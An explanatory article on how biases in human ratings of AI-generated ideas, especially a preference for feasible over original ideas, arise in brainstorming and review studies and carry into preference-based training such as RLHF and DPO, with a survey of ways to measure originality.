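# Biases in human ratings of AI-generated ideas and their effect on preference-based training

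## How ideas are rated and how ratings train a model

Biases in human ratings of AI-generated ideas are systematic errors that people make when they score, compare or choose among ideas from a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The ideas may be research proposals, product concepts or story plots. People use the ratings to decide which ideas to pursue, and developers use them to train the next version of the model to produce more of what raters liked. A bias shared by a few hundred raters can therefore affect everyone who later asks that model for an idea.

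Long before language models, psychologists found in brainstorming experiments that people who had just listed ideas tended to choose the feasible ones over the original ones. Whether people do the same with a machine's ideas is an empirical question, and studying it requires clear definitions, because people blur the differences between "original", "creative", "feasible" and "good" in ordinary speech, and researchers fairly often do too.

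### What a rater can judge about an idea

Most psychologists who define creativity require both novelty and usefulness, a definition whose history Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger reviewed in 2012. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the usual reason for requiring more than novelty, which is that a meaningless string of letters can be new and still be worthless. Kant had already remarked that there can be "original nonsense". Some philosophers nevertheless deny that creative things must have value. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it fails at torture. This disagreement matters little for rating, since a rater can score novelty and usefulness separately without deciding whether the device is creative. Runco has since argued that AI makes it necessary to update the definition, and that authenticity and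 intentionality best distinguish human creativity from the artificial kind. But both are properties of the maker, which a rater cannot observe in an unsigned proposal.

Studies of ratings use "novelty" and "originality" interchangeably to mean how far an idea departs from what is already known or commonly proposed. Feasibility is how easily someone could carry out the idea with the means available. Usefulness is how well the idea would serve its purpose if someone carried it out.

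Researchers have often used feasibility as a measure of usefulness. According to Rietzschel's *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), brainstorming researchers usually define quality as originality plus "some measure of appropriateness". Judges typically rate originality and feasibility, and an idea counts as good if it passes an arbitrary cutoff on both. Dean, Hender and colleagues (2006) reviewed 90 studies in *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas* and found that some called an idea creative if it was novel, while others also required it to be applicable, effective and implementable. Two papers can therefore both report that people overlook creative ideas but define "creative" differently.

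Rating research ideas has a further complication, because a hypothesis can be true or false. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses derived from their own preprints on separate scales for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. On a fourth scale, the scientists rated how favourably they would view adopting the hypothesis, which is closer to a decision than to a property of the idea.

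An invented example shows how far the scores can come apart. Suppose a model proposes that patients go home sooner after a hip operation if they lie in bed listening to recordings of their own footsteps. On a scale from 1 to 9, a surgeon might give this:

- originality 8, having never come across anything of the sort
- feasibility 8, since a trial needs little more than a phone, a ward and willing patients
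- usefulness 7, because a cheap treatment that freed beds early would be worth having
- probability of being true 2

The surgeon's disbelief should affect only the last score. If it also lowers the feasibility score ("this won't work"), the ratings will seem to show a preference for feasible ideas when the surgeon only doubted a hypothesis. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), which looks at AI benchmarks, takes the similar view that evaluations of research ideas are easiest to interpret when novelty, feasibility and the usefulness of feedback are kept separate.

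Scoring an idea also differs from choosing it. *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* (2024) separates idea evaluation, which is assessing options against standards such as originality, from idea selection, which is the yes-or-no decision whether to take an idea further. The surgeon can give an honest 8 for originality and still decline to run the trial. Researchers who see only the refusal can't tell whether the surgeon missed the originality or noticed it and didn't want it.

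### When a preference for feasible ideas is a bias

The refusal may be sensible. Time and money are limited, and an idea that nobody can carry out yields nothing, except perhaps a better idea later. Suppose a laboratory has a 90% chance of completing a routine project with a benefit of 10 units, and a 10% chance of completing an ambitious one with a benefit of 50. The routine project yields 9 units on average and the ambitious one 5, so the laboratory should choose the routine project. If the ambitious project's benefit were 200 units, it would yield 20 on average and be the better choice. Raters seldom know which of these situations applies.

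Research proposals seem to face a trade-off between novelty and feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots the scores that experts gave to proposals in an earlier study by Si and colleagues, and the proposals with higher novelty scores tended to have lower feasibility scores. The plot can't show whether novel ideas are actually less feasible or whether raters mark them down because they have never seen anyone carry them out.

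So a "feasibility preference" is a bias only if raters favor feasibility over originality more than the task or later outcomes justify. Measuring that bias requires a standard for comparison, and researchers have three candidates.

One benchmark for judging a rater's choice is the instruction the rater received. If the task was to pick the most original idea and the rater picked the most practical one, the rater departed from the task. In brainstorming experiments by Rietzschel et al., telling participants to choose creative or original ideas raised the originality of their choices, but lowered their satisfaction and the rated effectiveness of what they chose. This benchmark doesn't help when the instruction was merely to pick the better idea, because a rater who reads "better" as "more practical" is still following it.

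Selected ideas can be compared with a random choice from the same pool. If the ideas in a pool average 5 for originality and the ones people select average 4, a random choice would have kept more originality on average. This comparison is easy to make and doesn't require a theory of what raters should want, but it shows only that selection reduced originality, not that the raters chose badly. Where originality and feasibility conflict, anyone who selects for feasibility will tend to choose ideas below the pool's average for originality, even if they have good reasons for doing so.

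Ratings can also be checked against how the ideas later turned out. If raters keep rejecting original ideas that go on to succeed, they are giving originality too little weight, whatever their instructions were. This is the most telling evidence and the hardest to get, because raters normally score research ideas before any experiment has produced a result, and nobody learns how a rejected idea would have fared. Carrying out every idea regardless of its score would avoid this problem. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) partly does this. Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees scored forty ideas, ten from each of four methods, and an automated research system worked on the same ideas. There were only forty reviews, about one per idea. An automated system is also limited in what it can carry out, so its outcomes may again favour feasible ideas.

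The same choice can look biased by one of these benchmarks but not by another. A rater told to find "promising" ideas may follow the instruction and pick ideas that later succeed, even though those ideas are less original than a random draw. It therefore means little to call that rater biased without naming the benchmark.

### From ratings to a trained model

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a request for a research idea, it may well continue with another request, because one question often follows another in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers, which makes it something like an assistant. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four stages in the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): SFT, generating preference data, training a reward model,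 and reinforcement learning.

To create preference data, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The rater is increasingly a language model, called a "model judge". Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, points out that training on preference data operates only on sampled answers. Raters therefore can't choose an idea that never appears in a comparison, even if they would have preferred it.

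A reward model then turns the comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with an altered output: it takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, *r*. To connect the numbers with people's choices, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference counts, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the same model in terms of strengths: each answer has a strength of e^r, and A's chance of winning is A's share of the two strengths added together. (The basic formula has no place for a rater who finds the answers equally good, which is why that paper extends it.)

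During training, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the reward model's predicted win rates move towards the win rates in the human data. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer idea A to idea B. Solving the formula for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85

If 90 raters preferred A, the gap would be ln(90/10), about 2.2, and if 50 did, it would be zero. A real reward model won't match every pair exactly, because it often has only one or two judgements for a given pair and has to generalize from similar pairs.

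The number 0.85 doesn't show whether the seventy raters thought A was easier to carry out, found it easier to read, or mistook it for the newer idea. Developers can keep some of that information by collecting separate ratings for each quality. Bao and colleagues turned their scientists' separate scores into pairs and trained a model on a version of the Bradley–Terry objective that also used the size of the rating gap. When they trained on the novelty ratings alone, the model picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses in 64% of test pairs. On feasibility it agreed with the scientists in only 45%, slightly worse than chance, so its novelty scores could not substitute for feasibility scores.

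In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives the quantity to maximize, which in words is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL term measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one produced by SFT, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. For the two ideas above, this multiplies the odds of A against B by 70/30, about 2.3, when β is 1, and by the square of that, about 5.4, when β is 0.5.

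Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets from comparisons to a trained model by a shorter route. It turns the solution around, so that the reward appears in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(answer) = β × ln(trained probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer trains the language model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the method's equivalence to RLHF rests on an implicit assumption. Both methods start from the same comparisons, so a bias in those comparisons can affect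 the language model under either one.

### Three errors that can produce the same preference

Raters can undervalue originality through the feasibility preference already described, which concerns the work an idea would take. They can also do so through typicality bias, a preference for familiar or predictable wording when quality is otherwise equal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers to which base models give a higher probability, even when the answers are matched on correctness.

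Raters can mistake apparent novelty for real novelty. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. A similar distinction applies to raters, since a proposal that surprises its reader may be twenty years old. Bao and colleagues warn that unfamiliar phrasing can also make an idea sound original when it adds nothing to what is known. Strange text does not reliably contain new ideas either. According to work reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices less predictable, is only weakly related to judged novelty and more strongly related to incoherence.

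Unfamiliar wording can lower a proposal's rating from one person, who finds it awkward, and raise its rating from another, who finds it fresh. Averaging the two ratings might cancel out these biases and make the panel look unbiased.

Each error therefore needs its own test. Rewriting all proposals in one style, as Si and colleagues did before their raters saw them, removes much of the difference in wording but not the difference in feasibility. A search of earlier work can show whether an idea is new, but not whether a rater would choose it. People who prefer the more predictable of two equally correct answers won't necessarily fund the easier of two experiments, and a panel that keeps choosing the easier experiment may still judge correctly which one is new.

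## How people choose among ideas, and why they pass over original ones

Alex Osborn, the advertising man who made brainstorming popular in the 1950s, believed that producing more ideas leads to better ones. If one idea in fifty is excellent, a list of a hundred is more likely to contain an excellent idea than a list of twenty. Later experiments found that people who produce more ideas do tend to produce more good ones. But someone still has to choose an idea from the list, and for almost fifty years researchers hardly studied whether people choose well.

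Studies of how people choose among ideas have used ideas written by people, mostly students. The results are still relevant to AI-generated ideas, because rating a list of proposals is much the same task regardless of where the list came from.

### Choosing after a brainstorm

Rietzschel ran a series of selection experiments in the Netherlands with Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, and they published the first in a journal in 2006. In it, 138 students, most of them from the University of Amsterdam's psychology department, worked in groups of three on ways to improve education there. Some groups brainstormed together in one room. In the others, called nominal groups, the members worked alone and the experimenters combined their lists afterwards. Each group that had brainstormed together then picked and ranked the four best ideas together, while the other students each did this alone.

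A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility, without knowing which condition it came from. Using hypnosis to help students concentrate counted as highly original, and teaching courses in smaller groups counted as highly unoriginal.

The nominal groups produced about 57 ideas each, compared with 27 for the groups that talked, and 13 good ideas compared with 4, counting an idea as good if it scored above average on both scales. But they didn't choose better ideas. The number of good ideas on a list had almost no correlation with the originality of the ideas chosen from it (r = 0.02), and on average the chosen ideas were about as original and feasible as those on the full lists. Choosing at random would have worked about as well. The students still rated their satisfaction with the chosen ideas at around 7 out of 9.

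This isn't yet evidence that people pass over original ideas, because a random draw doesn't favour feasible ones either. The lists also averaged only about 1.5 for originality on the five-point scale, so even someone looking for original ideas would have found few.

When pairs of participants brainstormed about health instead, they did lean towards feasibility. In every condition, they chose ideas that were less original and more feasible than the ones they had produced. People tend to give stock answers about health, such as eating more fruit and vegetables, and Rietzschel suspects that the topic doesn't lend itself to creative ideas.

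### What people take "best" to mean

The students knew that the task was about creativity, but they were told only to choose the best ideas. Rietzschel then tested whether asking for originality would lead to more original choices. He gave 30 more students a list each from the first experiment. Half had to choose on the basis of originality and feasibility, and the rest had to choose the best four. Those given the explicit criteria reported relying on originality much more (3.8 against 1.7 on a five-point scale), yet their choices were no more original.

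A possible explanation is that most people think an idea can't be both original and feasible, so they get stuck when asked for both. Rietzschel therefore dropped feasibility from the instruction. In the next experiment, 85 students chose four ideas from the same list of 50, which ranged from dull to original and from impractical to easy. About half were told to pick the "most creative" ideas and the others the "best". In a further experiment, 102 students wrote their own ideas and chose one. Some were told to be as original as possible, both in writing and in choosing, while the others were told to draw on their experience as students.

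| Ideas to choose from | Instruction | Originality of the pool | Originality of the choices | Satisfaction with the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ideas by other people | pick the best | 2.18 | 1.96 | 4.3 |
| 50 ideas by other people | pick the most creative | 2.18 | 2.78 | 3.8 |
| own ideas | rely on own experience | 2.19 | 2.12 | about 4.3 |
| own ideas | be original | 2.31 | 2.64 | about 3.9 |

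(All scores are on five-point scales.)

Students who looked for the best of the 50 ideas chose ideas that were less original on average than the full list, while those who looked for creative ideas chose ones that were much more original. The difference between 2.12 and 2.19 in the third row is small enough to be due to chance.

The students could tell which ideas were original. Everyone in the 50-idea experiment also rated the whole list, and their average originality ratings agreed closely with those of the trained raters (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they didn't judge how good an idea was by its originality. Students who reported trying harder to pick the best ideas also reported trying harder to pick feasible ones (r = 0.64) and ones they would like to see happen (r = 0.70), but trying less to pick original ones (r = −0.40). Once Rietzschel controlled for how much students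 had aimed for originality and feasibility, the instruction had no significant remaining effect on the originality of their choices.

The students also didn't have to give up much feasibility to get originality. In the 102-student experiment, the chosen ideas were about equally feasible under both instructions. In the 50-idea experiment, students who chose creative ideas gave up feasibility only if they had rated the whole list first. Rietzschel guesses that rating made them aware of which ideas were original and impractical, and that they chose those ideas because they believed the two qualities go together.

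In both experiments, however, participants who received the instruction were less satisfied with their choices. Students who wrote their own ideas were happier with their choice the more they had aimed to solve a problem they had experienced themselves (r = 0.38), and less happy the more they had aimed for originality (r = −0.25). The instruction seems to have changed what people chose but not what they wanted.

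Some students in the 102-student experiment brainstormed only about lectures instead of about education in general. The narrower topic made their lists of ideas more original, but not the ideas they chose. Having more original ideas to choose from apparently doesn't help much when people aren't looking for originality. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2014), in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, report the same pattern from the same design. This is probably the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

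### Favourites and careful choice

People might be especially poor judges of their own ideas because they get attached to a favourite while brainstorming. Video recordings of the first experiment suggest this, as groups often leafed quickly through the pile until somebody announced that one idea had been very good. But students who chose from strangers' lists did no better when they looked for the "best" ideas. Asking for creative or original ideas worked with both kinds of list. These comparisons are between experiments that used different lists, so they can't exclude a moderate effect of ownership.

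Another possible explanation is that people don't read the list carefully enough. Rietzschel had 55 students brainstorm alone and then choose one of their ideas. Some first marked the ideas worth keeping, others first crossed out the ones that weren't, and the rest chose directly. Students who crossed ideas out kept ten on average, against six for those who marked them, but the final choices were at chance level whatever the procedure. With only about nine students in each of the six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. In the larger 50-idea experiment, rating every idea beforehand also didn't make the choices significantly more original.

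Careful thought may even make people's choices worse. Yingying Zhu, Simone Ritter and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who went by intuition were better at picking creative ideas from a list of 18 than people who deliberated. But Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford found that people chose more original ideas when the experimenters encouraged them to analyse originality actively, according to *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* (Calic, El Shamy and colleagues, 2020). Both results could be right if the effect of deliberation depends on what people think about. People who deliberate without direction may spend the extra time coming up with practical objections instead of considering originality. This is speculation, and neither experiment was designed to test it.

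### Having to carry out the idea

People who choose an idea often have to carry it out, which is a good reason to care about feasibility. *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection* (van Broekhoven, Belfi and Borghans, 2022) reports a field experiment in 13 Dutch primary schools that varied whether children expected to carry out the idea they chose, while keeping the instruction the same.

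The 403 children, between 10 and 13 years old, first rated 20 ideas for making a stuffed elephant more fun to play with, from enlarging it to having it spit fire. They rated feasibility by picking one of five faces, from a frown to a smile, and originality by guessing how many children out of ten would have come up with the idea. They later read that a toy factory wanted original ideas and would try them out on a paper elephant. About half learned that they would build the elephant themselves, and the others learned that they would build a toy for monkeys instead. All then had to choose five original ideas, and from those the two most original.

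The builders picked ideas that the children had earlier rated 1.16 points more feasible on a five-point scale and 0.43 points less original. The difference in feasibility is large, at about one standard deviation, and the difference in originality is about 0.38 standard deviations. The results also held with ratings from teachers and creativity researchers in place of the children's.

The fall in originality might be a side effect of the move towards feasible ideas, since children who thought an idea original tended to think it hard to build (a correlation of −0.36). Van Broekhoven and colleagues therefore fitted a model that estimates the influence of both qualities at once. Among children who didn't expect to build the elephant, each extra point of feasibility multiplied the odds of choosing an idea by 0.62, so they tended to avoid easy ideas, and each extra point of originality multiplied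 the odds by 1.20. Multiplying these figures by the estimated effects of having to build gives about 1.26 for feasibility and 1.03 for originality among the builders, so originality had little effect on their choices even though it was the only quality they were asked to look for.

The children rated the ideas before they knew about the building, so the prospect of it can't have changed how original the ideas looked to them. They knew which ideas were original and chose others. The experiment doesn't show why. They may have been afraid of failing in front of their classmates, or they may have thought the original ideas would be too hard to build with the glue, string and bandages on the table. The researchers picked this age group because children become more conformist at about that age, so adults might react less strongly.

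A paid rater who scores a proposal and never sees it again is in the same position as the children who built for the monkeys. If people prefer feasible ideas mainly because they will have to do the work, such a rater should prefer them less strongly than a scientist choosing next year's project.

### Uncertainty

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) offer a more general cause in *The Bias Against Creativity*. Nobody knows whether a new idea will work, and people dislike uncertainty, so they may dislike new ideas without admitting it, perhaps even to themselves. Asking people directly wouldn't reveal this dislike, because almost everyone claims to like creativity.

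The researchers therefore used the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from reaction times. Participants sort words with two keys. In one round, words such as "novel" and "inventive" share a key with pleasant words such as "sunshine", while in another they share it with unpleasant words such as "vomit". Words such as "practical" and "useful" are always assigned to the other key. If someone is faster when the creative words share a key with the unpleasant ones, their score is positive, which the researchers read as a bias against creativity relative to practicality. A negative score means the reverse.

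In their first experiment, 28 of 73 participants learned that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, and the other 45 heard nothing about extra money. A pilot study had confirmed that the lottery prospect made people feel more uncertain. The lottery group averaged 0.15 on the implicit test and the others −0.23, a difference of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. The two groups hardly differed when asked directly about their attitudes.

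In the second experiment, half of 140 undergraduates wrote an essay defending the claim that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half defended the claim that every problem has more than one. The one-solution group again had the higher implicit score (0.07 against −0.16). All the students then rated a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot and reduce blisters. The one-solution group gave it 5.06 out of 7 for creativity, and the other group gave it 5.76.

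These results suggest that uncertainty removed people's preference for creative words over practical ones. It's much less clear that uncertainty created a dislike of creativity, as people often conclude. The groups clearly differed from each other, but in both experiments the uncertain group's average score was only about 1.4 standard errors above zero, based on the published means and standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from neutrality. The test also measures only relative preference, so people who feel unsure may just become fonder of "practical" and "useful".

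The link between the implicit attitude and the rating of the shoe is even weaker. When Mueller and colleagues added the implicit score to their statistical model, the estimated effect of the essay on the ratings shrank only from 0.64 to 0.56 points, which leaves seven eighths of it to be explained by something else. Arguing for a single correct answer could make people rate more harshly, whatever their implicit attitude to novelty.

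The second experiment replicates the implicit result of the first with a new manipulation and a larger sample. But both experiments come from the same team and use the same test, and participants didn't have to choose between ideas in either one. The shoe can't stand in for such a choice, because students in a pretest rated it both highly creative and highly practical (5.8 out of 7 for each). A more useful study, preferably by researchers with no stake in the theory, would test whether uncertainty affects which idea people pick from a list.

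Calic and colleagues mention a study that points in this direction, in which Blair and Mumford found that people choosing ideas for new programmes disregarded original, risky and time-consuming ones. Of the last two reasons to reject an idea, though, only risk has much to do with uncertainty.

### Abstract thinking and surprise

People who think in general terms might be less bothered by practical obstacles, because these are details. Psychologists call it a high construal level when someone describes something by its purpose ("getting some exercise") and a low one when they describe it by its particulars ("going for a run"). In *The Role of Abstraction*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether abstract thinkers choose more creative ideas.

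In the first study, 130 Chinese adolescents filled in a short questionnaire that sorted them into abstract and concrete thinkers. They then saw ten ideas in all 45 possible pairs and picked the more creative idea in each pair by intuition. They did this once for unusual uses of a paper cup and once for advice to a person in emotional distress. The second study tried to induce abstract or concrete thinking in 129 new participants. Some wrote about why one should maintain a good mood, which is meant to prompt abstract thought, and others wrote about how to maintain one, which is meant to prompt concrete thought.

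In both studies, the abstract thinkers picked ideas with higher scores for overall creativity. Raters had also scored novelty separately, and the two groups' choices didn't differ significantly on that score in either study. In the second study, the abstract thinkers chose ideas that scored higher for applicability, which combines feasibility with how well the idea would solve the problem. The researchers conclude in the paper's abstract that abstract thinking promotes novelty in the choice of ideas about social problems, but the results don't support this. If anything, they suggest that abstract thinking helps people find ideas that work. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers lost the data that would have shown whether the why and how questions changed how people thought.

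Surprise may have the opposite effect and make ideas seem more original. Calic and colleagues argue that an idea surprises people more when they can't give it their full attention, and that they then mistake the surprise for novelty. They showed 71 adults fifteen alternative uses for a tin can, a brick and a ping-pong ball while high and low tones played once a second. One group had to count the high tones, while the other could ignore them. The group that counted rated the ideas as more novel but not more useful. Recordings of brain activity and pupil size confirmed that counting drew attention away from the ideas.

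The experimenters varied distraction and proposed surprise as the explanation for its effect. Before the analysis, they removed 21 of their 92 recruits for pressing the same keys repeatedly. Still, the result is a useful warning about tired or hurried raters. It concerns the error of seeing novelty where there is little, and doesn't explain why people pass over original ideas. A rater can make both mistakes in one sitting, by overestimating how new a proposal is and then rejecting it as impractical.

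### Grant and journal reviewers

Professionals may not be better at choosing ideas than students, who have little experience of it. Rietzschel cites work by Dean Keith Simonton, who found that creators in science and literature aren't very good at recognising their own best ideas and don't improve over their careers. This finding may apply less to reviewers, because they judge other people's work.

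The most informative study of grant reviewers is probably *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues. They set up a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The second effect may arise because experts see more of the flaws.

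Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, so the low scores for novel proposals can't be explained by those proposals going disproportionately to reviewers who were unusually strict or didn't understand them, as might happen in an ordinary competition. The novel proposals could still have been worse on average. The study can't rule this out, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal that a scientist has already written.

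*Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2022), by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, found, however, that among manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, including *Cell*, novel ones were more likely to be accepted. The study counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that rarely appear together. If reviewers and editors were hostile to novelty, we would expect the opposite result.

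The two studies measure novelty differently, and an unusual reference list is a fairly indirect sign of a new idea. Authors who expect trouble may also submit only the strongest of their unusual papers, which would then do well even with somewhat prejudiced reviewers. But the results needn't conflict. A grant proposal describes work that may fail, while a journal manuscript reports finished work, so much of the doubt about feasibility is gone and reviewers may find novelty easier to welcome. That would fit with what the Dutch children did. It would also make raters of AI-generated research ideas more like grant reviewers than journal reviewers, since they usually see a plan.

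### When the feasible idea is the better one

One objection to much of this evidence is that the students asked to pick the best ideas for their department may have done exactly that. They were going to attend the lectures, so they could reasonably prefer smaller classes to hypnosis. They followed their instructions, and the drop from 2.18 to 1.96 shows a difference between what they valued and what the experimenters were scoring.

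People asked to choose ideas that are both original and feasible still have to decide how to weigh the two criteria, and no weighting is the correct one. In the two experiments that used this instruction, choices were at chance level on both scales, which looks more like confusion than a preference for feasible ideas.

The objection has much less force when the instruction asks for originality alone. When Rietzschel gave adults such an instruction, most of the problem went away: they found the original ideas and chose them, if a little unhappily. This counts against the view that people are blind to originality or can't bring themselves to pick it. The children who expected to build their elephant are the clearest case of the opposite, because feasibility influenced their choices when nobody had asked for it. Even they have some defence. A child who has to produce an elephant by the end of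 the lesson has a reason to prefer one that can be made, whatever the toy factory wants. (One of the elephants in the published photographs was supposed to fly, so the materials did allow some ambition.)

The grant competition assigned reviewers at random, which answers another part of the objection. The novel proposals' low scores didn't come from a few badly matched reviewers, though the proposals may still have deserved them.

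The selection experiments also don't show whether people are right to prefer feasible ideas, because nobody carried out the rejected ones. The psychology department didn't try hypnosis, and the children built only what they had picked. The preference could be making people miss very valuable ideas or saving them a lot of wasted work, and the originality scores would be the same either way.

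## Measuring originality, feasibility and rater bias

In the brainstorming experiments, trained raters scored every idea for originality, and any conclusion about what people passed over depends on those scores. AI-generated ideas are harder to score because a language model can put an old idea into fresh words, or write a paragraph where a student would write three words. Researchers measure originality in several ways, which can give very different scores for the same idea because some depend on the idea itself and others on its wording.

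### Expert ratings

The usual method is to ask people who know the field to judge the work. The psychologist Teresa Amabile set out rules for this in 1982 as the consensual assessment technique. As *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* describes it, experienced judges work independently, see the products in random order and compare them with one another instead of with an outside standard. Amabile also recommends rating qualities besides creativity, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls the technique a "gold standard", though a cumbersome one.

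Nobody has an answer key for originality, so researchers check whether the judges agree. They usually report a reliability, from 0 to 1, for the judges' average score. If any two judges' scores correlate at r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Judges who agree only weakly can therefore still produce a reliable average. With r = 0.3, the average of ten judges has a reliability of 0.81. In *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*, four judges scored unusual uses for everyday objects with a reliability of 0.93, which implies about 0.77 for a single judge.

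Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. Those who all distrust unfamiliar methods will give similar ratings, and training raises agreement partly by teaching everyone the same rules. Scores can also agree without being informative. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from two intensively trained students. The ratings had a reliability of 0.93, but 94% of the scores were 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such ratings can identify the rare highly original idea, but they barely distinguish between ordinary ones.

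*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) asked people rating metaphors from 0 to 100 to give about as many ratings below 50 as above, to spread the scores out. This makes the scores strictly relative, so about half the metaphors in a dull pool will look fairly novel. Amabile's rule of comparing products with one another has a similar but weaker effect. So an average of 6 from one study of AI ideas and an average of 5 from another don't show which model had the more original ideas.

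### Rarity and distance

Researchers can measure originality without judges' opinions by counting how many people had the same idea. If m of N people had it, its rarity is 1 − m/N. *MuseRAG* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) compared this formula with three others. One of them is a tiered score that gives an idea 3 points if at most 1% of people had it, 2 points if at most 3% did, 1 point if at most 10% did, and 0 otherwise.

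Someone still has to decide which answers express the same idea. "Hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" are clearly the same use for a brick, but many cases are less obvious. When two research assistants sorted the same 5,703 ideas, which 109 people had produced in five tasks, one made about 400 groups per task and the other about 231. An idea in a group by itself earns 3 points because only 1 person in 109 gave it, but the same idea earns 1 point if it is grouped with nine other people's answers. The participants' overall originality scores still correlated at 0.72 to 0.79 between the two assistants, depending on the formula.

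Rarity always depends on a reference sample, so an idea can be rare among students but routine among engineers. *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities* (2022) notes that rarity can't be used to rank two ideas that nobody in the sample had. This is a serious problem for research proposals, since almost every detailed proposal is unique in its pool. Nonsensical ideas also count as rare in any sample.

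Semantic distance replaces counting with geometry. A program represents each word or phrase as a vector, a long list of numbers learned from the way words occur together in text, and computes

distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two vectors)

Domanti and colleagues give the example of using a shovel to throw tennis balls for a dog. The semantic distance between "shovel" and that use is 0.63, which is one minus the cosine (0.37) of the 68-degree angle between them. "Coffee" is 0.46 from "drink" and 0.93 from "write", although nobody would call writing over a coffee original. In the research they review, semantic distance had a correlation of only 0.20 with people's ratings of responses. A language model fine-tuned on thousands of human originality ratings reached a correlation of 0.81, but a model trained to imitate raters can't reveal an error that those raters share.

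### Unusual wording

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) measure a text's originality by how little of it could be assembled from snippets already on the web. Their program searches a huge collection of web pages for every sequence of at least L consecutive words from the text, and can also search for close paraphrases. The text's L-uniqueness is the share of its words that aren't in any matching sequence. If 60 words of a 100-word proposal occur in matching sequences of five words or more, its 5-uniqueness is 0.40. The Creativity Index is the sum of these shares over a range of values of L.

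Readers don't seem to share this notion of creativity. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had readers rate 100 human-written and 100 model-written stories on eleven scales, without telling them who had written each story. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity and no more than 0.11 with any other scale.

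The relation is stronger for single expressions. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers mark whether expressions in short passages of fiction made sense, fitted their context and were novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. When an expression's word sequences were one standard deviation rarer in a language model's training text, the odds that a writer found it creative were about twice as high. But writers still judged expressions in the top quarter for rarity not creative about 91% of the time.

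This figure is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems. The writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel, so even a perfect measure would have had mostly uncreative expressions in its top quarter. Stronger evidence is that about a quarter of the creative expressions were below average in rarity. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer admired for its foreshadowing.

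The writers' own agreement on novelty was 0.78, on a measure that is zero for people who decide by tossing a coin. But the novel label was so rare that two people who each marked a random 7% of the expressions would score about 0.74. Much of the writers' agreement is therefore about which expressions weren't novel.

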